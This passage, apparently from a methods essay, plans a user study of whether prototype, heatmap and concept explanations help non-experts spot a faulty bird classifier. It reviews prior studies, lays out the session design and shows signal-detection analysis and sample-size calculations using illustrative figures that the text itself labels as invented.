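| SmoothGrad (heatmap) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV (importance of chosen concepts) | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, every type of explanation lowered the rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, so the typical participant still didn't reject it. Training images, which are the closest of these explanations to prototypes, lowered the rating of the normal model just as much. The images seem to have made people generally more sceptical without helping them find the fault. With a warning, only people who were shown TCAV results rejected the faulty model. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, but someone has to choose the concept first.

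Colin and colleagues found a much larger benefit from one of the same heatmap methods. Their classifier separated huskies from wolves mainly by the background, such as snow or grass, and nobody told participants this. After three rounds of practice, people who had seen SmoothGrad maps correctly predicted 78.0% of the classifier's answers on new photographs, and those who had seen GradCAM maps predicted 84.1%. People without explanations predicted 62.9%. Snowy backgrounds may be easier to notice than the cues in the dog-breed study. The question participants were asked may also matter, because a person can work out that snow leads the classifier to answer "wolf" and still not know whether to recommend it.

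*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the pessimistic conclusion, arguing that some types of explanation may be effective at revealing an unknown cue. It proposes a score for how well any type does this. However, people may still overlook a difference that such a score detects.

The study also needs a network that hasn't learned the cue. When Adebayo and colleagues ran normal models on images with an added tag, the heatmaps often highlighted the tag. The heatmaps' similarity to a map showing only the tag ranged from 0.41 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. The simplest solution is to repeat the study with a clean network and the same tagged photographs. A participant who reports the tag for both networks has noticed something odd in the picture but hasn't learned what the faulty network does.

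### Running the session

The learning phase has three rounds. In each round, participants see five photographs with the network's answers and their group's display, then take a short test. Species names stay hidden so that participants can't use what they know about birds. The prototypes have no class labels because participants in Davoodi and colleagues' study could guess the network's choice by counting class numbers.

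In each test, participants see new photographs without explanations and guess whether the network answered A or B. Explanations are withheld because a ProtoPNet display would reveal the answer by showing prototypes of the predicted species. Colin and colleagues tested people this way, with seven new images per test, and let them look back at the examples so that the test measured understanding more than memory.

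Hase and Bansal's results suggest that this is a demanding test for prototypes. They tested prototype explanations on film reviews and income records. When people predicted the model's answers on new inputs without seeing explanations, the prototypes they had seen earlier lowered their accuracy by 2.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval for the change about −12 to +7). When people could still see the explanation and predicted how the answer would change after an edit to the input, accuracy rose by 9.5 points (about +1 to +18). These results suggest that prototypes may help only when people can see them next to the input. But the 9.5-point gain was one of two significant results in 20 comparisons, and about one would be expected by chance.

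Their participants took the test before and after seeing explanations, so practice could have contributed to any improvement. Colin and colleagues avoided this by giving each person only one kind of explanation. As a control, they used maps that highlight eye-catching parts of an image without using the classifier. The evidence is weak for their conclusion that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The control group's scores were 0.95 times those of people without explanations on huskies and wolves, 1.02 times on leaves and 0.94 times on foxes.

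**Judging with explanations.** Participants see new photographs with the network's answer and their group's display, and decide whether the answer is right. They know that half the answers are wrong. This part comes after the prediction tests so that the extra explanations can't affect the results of those tests.

**Naming prototypes.** Finally, participants who saw prototypes describe what some of the prototypes respond to, such as "red crown". Another person, who sees only this description, predicts which of two new photographs activates the prototype more. Participants must fix the description in advance, because people can usually make a vague idea fit the next picture. The new photographs should include moderate activations and come from a different source, to avoid the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT.

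Descriptions of the random copy's prototypes serve as a baseline, as random networks do for sparse autoencoder features. If these descriptions predict activations as well as descriptions of the trained model's prototypes do, then being able to name a prototype is not evidence that training gave it a meaning.

Researchers should choose prototypes by a rule, which makes it harder to attribute differences between methods to hand-picked examples. For example, *DisParQ* took random test images and used one of the four most important prototypes for each prediction, without telling participants which method had produced it. Participants found the matching region 69% of the time with DisParQ's prototypes, compared with 60% and 52% for two other methods and 25% expected from guessing. It also helps to register the main comparison before collecting data, so that nobody can choose the most flattering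 one afterwards.

### Analysing the answers

Suppose people with real explanations endorse 75% of the network's correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. They then judge 75% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones accurately. If half the answers they see are correct, their overall accuracy is 57.5%.

Signal detection theory separates how well people distinguish right from wrong answers from how readily they say "right". It uses the function z, which converts a share into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle:

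- d-prime = z(share of correct answers endorsed) − z(share of wrong answers endorsed)
- criterion = −½ × [z(share of correct answers endorsed) + z(share of wrong answers endorsed)]

Here z(0.75) is 0.674 and z(0.60) is 0.253, so d-prime is 0.42 and the criterion is −0.46. A d-prime of 0 would mean people can't tell right answers from wrong ones, and a negative criterion means they lean towards endorsing. For comparison, HIVE's results give a d-prime of 0.53 for ProtoPNet and 0.09 for ProtoTree.

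The other groups' invented results show what this adds:

| Group | Correct endorsed | Wrong endorsed | Accuracy | d-prime | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 55% | 50% | 52.5% | 0.13 | −0.06 |
| Placebo | 70% | 65% | 52.5% | 0.14 | −0.45 |
| Randomised weights | 72% | 65% | 53.5% | 0.20 | −0.48 |
| Real explanation | 75% | 60% | 57.5% | 0.42 | −0.46 |

A study that looked only at correct answers would report that explanations raised endorsement from 55% to 75%, but the placebo accounts for 15 of those 20 points. Any display makes people more willing to agree, but only the real explanation clearly helps them tell right answers from wrong ones.

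Even that help is small. Without any bias towards endorsing, a d-prime of 0.42 would give an accuracy of only 58.3%. If the network were right 90% of the time and people endorsed answers at the same rates, 8.2% of the answers they endorsed would be wrong, compared with 10% of all answers. People might also endorse more of the errors when errors are rare, so the benefit in real use could be even smaller.

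### How many people the study needs

Telling an accuracy of 57.5% from the 50% expected by guessing takes about 350 independent judgements. This assumes the usual 5% significance threshold and 80% power, meaning that the study would detect the difference four times out of five:

n = [ (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.575 × 0.425)) ÷ 0.075 ]² ≈ 350

It would be tempting to collect these from 18 people with 20 judgements each. But answers from one person tend to resemble each other. Someone who trusts computers may endorse almost everything, and asking that person 20 times gives much less information than asking 20 people once. If each person gives m answers with a correlation of r between them, the number of judgements has to grow by this factor:

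1 + (m − 1) × r

If each person gives 20 answers and the correlation is 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the study needs about 1,000 judgements from 51 people. Answers about the same photograph are also correlated, because some birds are easier than others. Hase and Bansal accounted for both kinds of correlation by repeatedly resampling their participants and test items when they calculated confidence intervals.

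Comparing two groups takes more people, because both accuracies are uncertain. Detecting a difference between 57.5% and 50% takes about 700 independent judgements per group. With the same correlation, that is about 100 people per group, or 400 in all. Detecting half that difference would take about four times as many. Colin and colleagues had about 30 people per group, with 21 answers each. That was enough to detect GradCAM's 21-point advantage on huskies and wolves, but a study of that size could easily miss a difference of 7.5 points.

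### What the study can't settle

The participants are not experts, so the results may not carry over to experts. A radiologist could still recognise a tumour with the class names hidden, and would also be quicker to notice a placebo. The researcher would need to repeat the study with radiologists, and recruiting 100 of them is hard.

A single session also can't show what happens after months of use. Participants in Colin and colleagues' experiments spent about five to eight minutes on the task. With longer use, people might learn a network's tendencies from its mistakes, or they might become more confident without understanding it better, as some of the music listeners in Kulesza and colleagues' study did over five days.

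The hardest case is a component that affects the network's decisions but that people have no name for. A prototype might respond to a texture that people can neither describe nor reliably see. Participants would then do no better with the real explanation than with the placebo, just as if the explanation misrepresented the network. Tests such as ablation can show whether the prototype affects the decision, but they can't make the prototype understandable. Colin and colleagues found that a deletion-based measure of faithfulness didn't predict which heatmaps helped people. None of the heatmaps helped with two similar species of fox, probably because they highlighted regions of the image without showing which features in those regions mattered.
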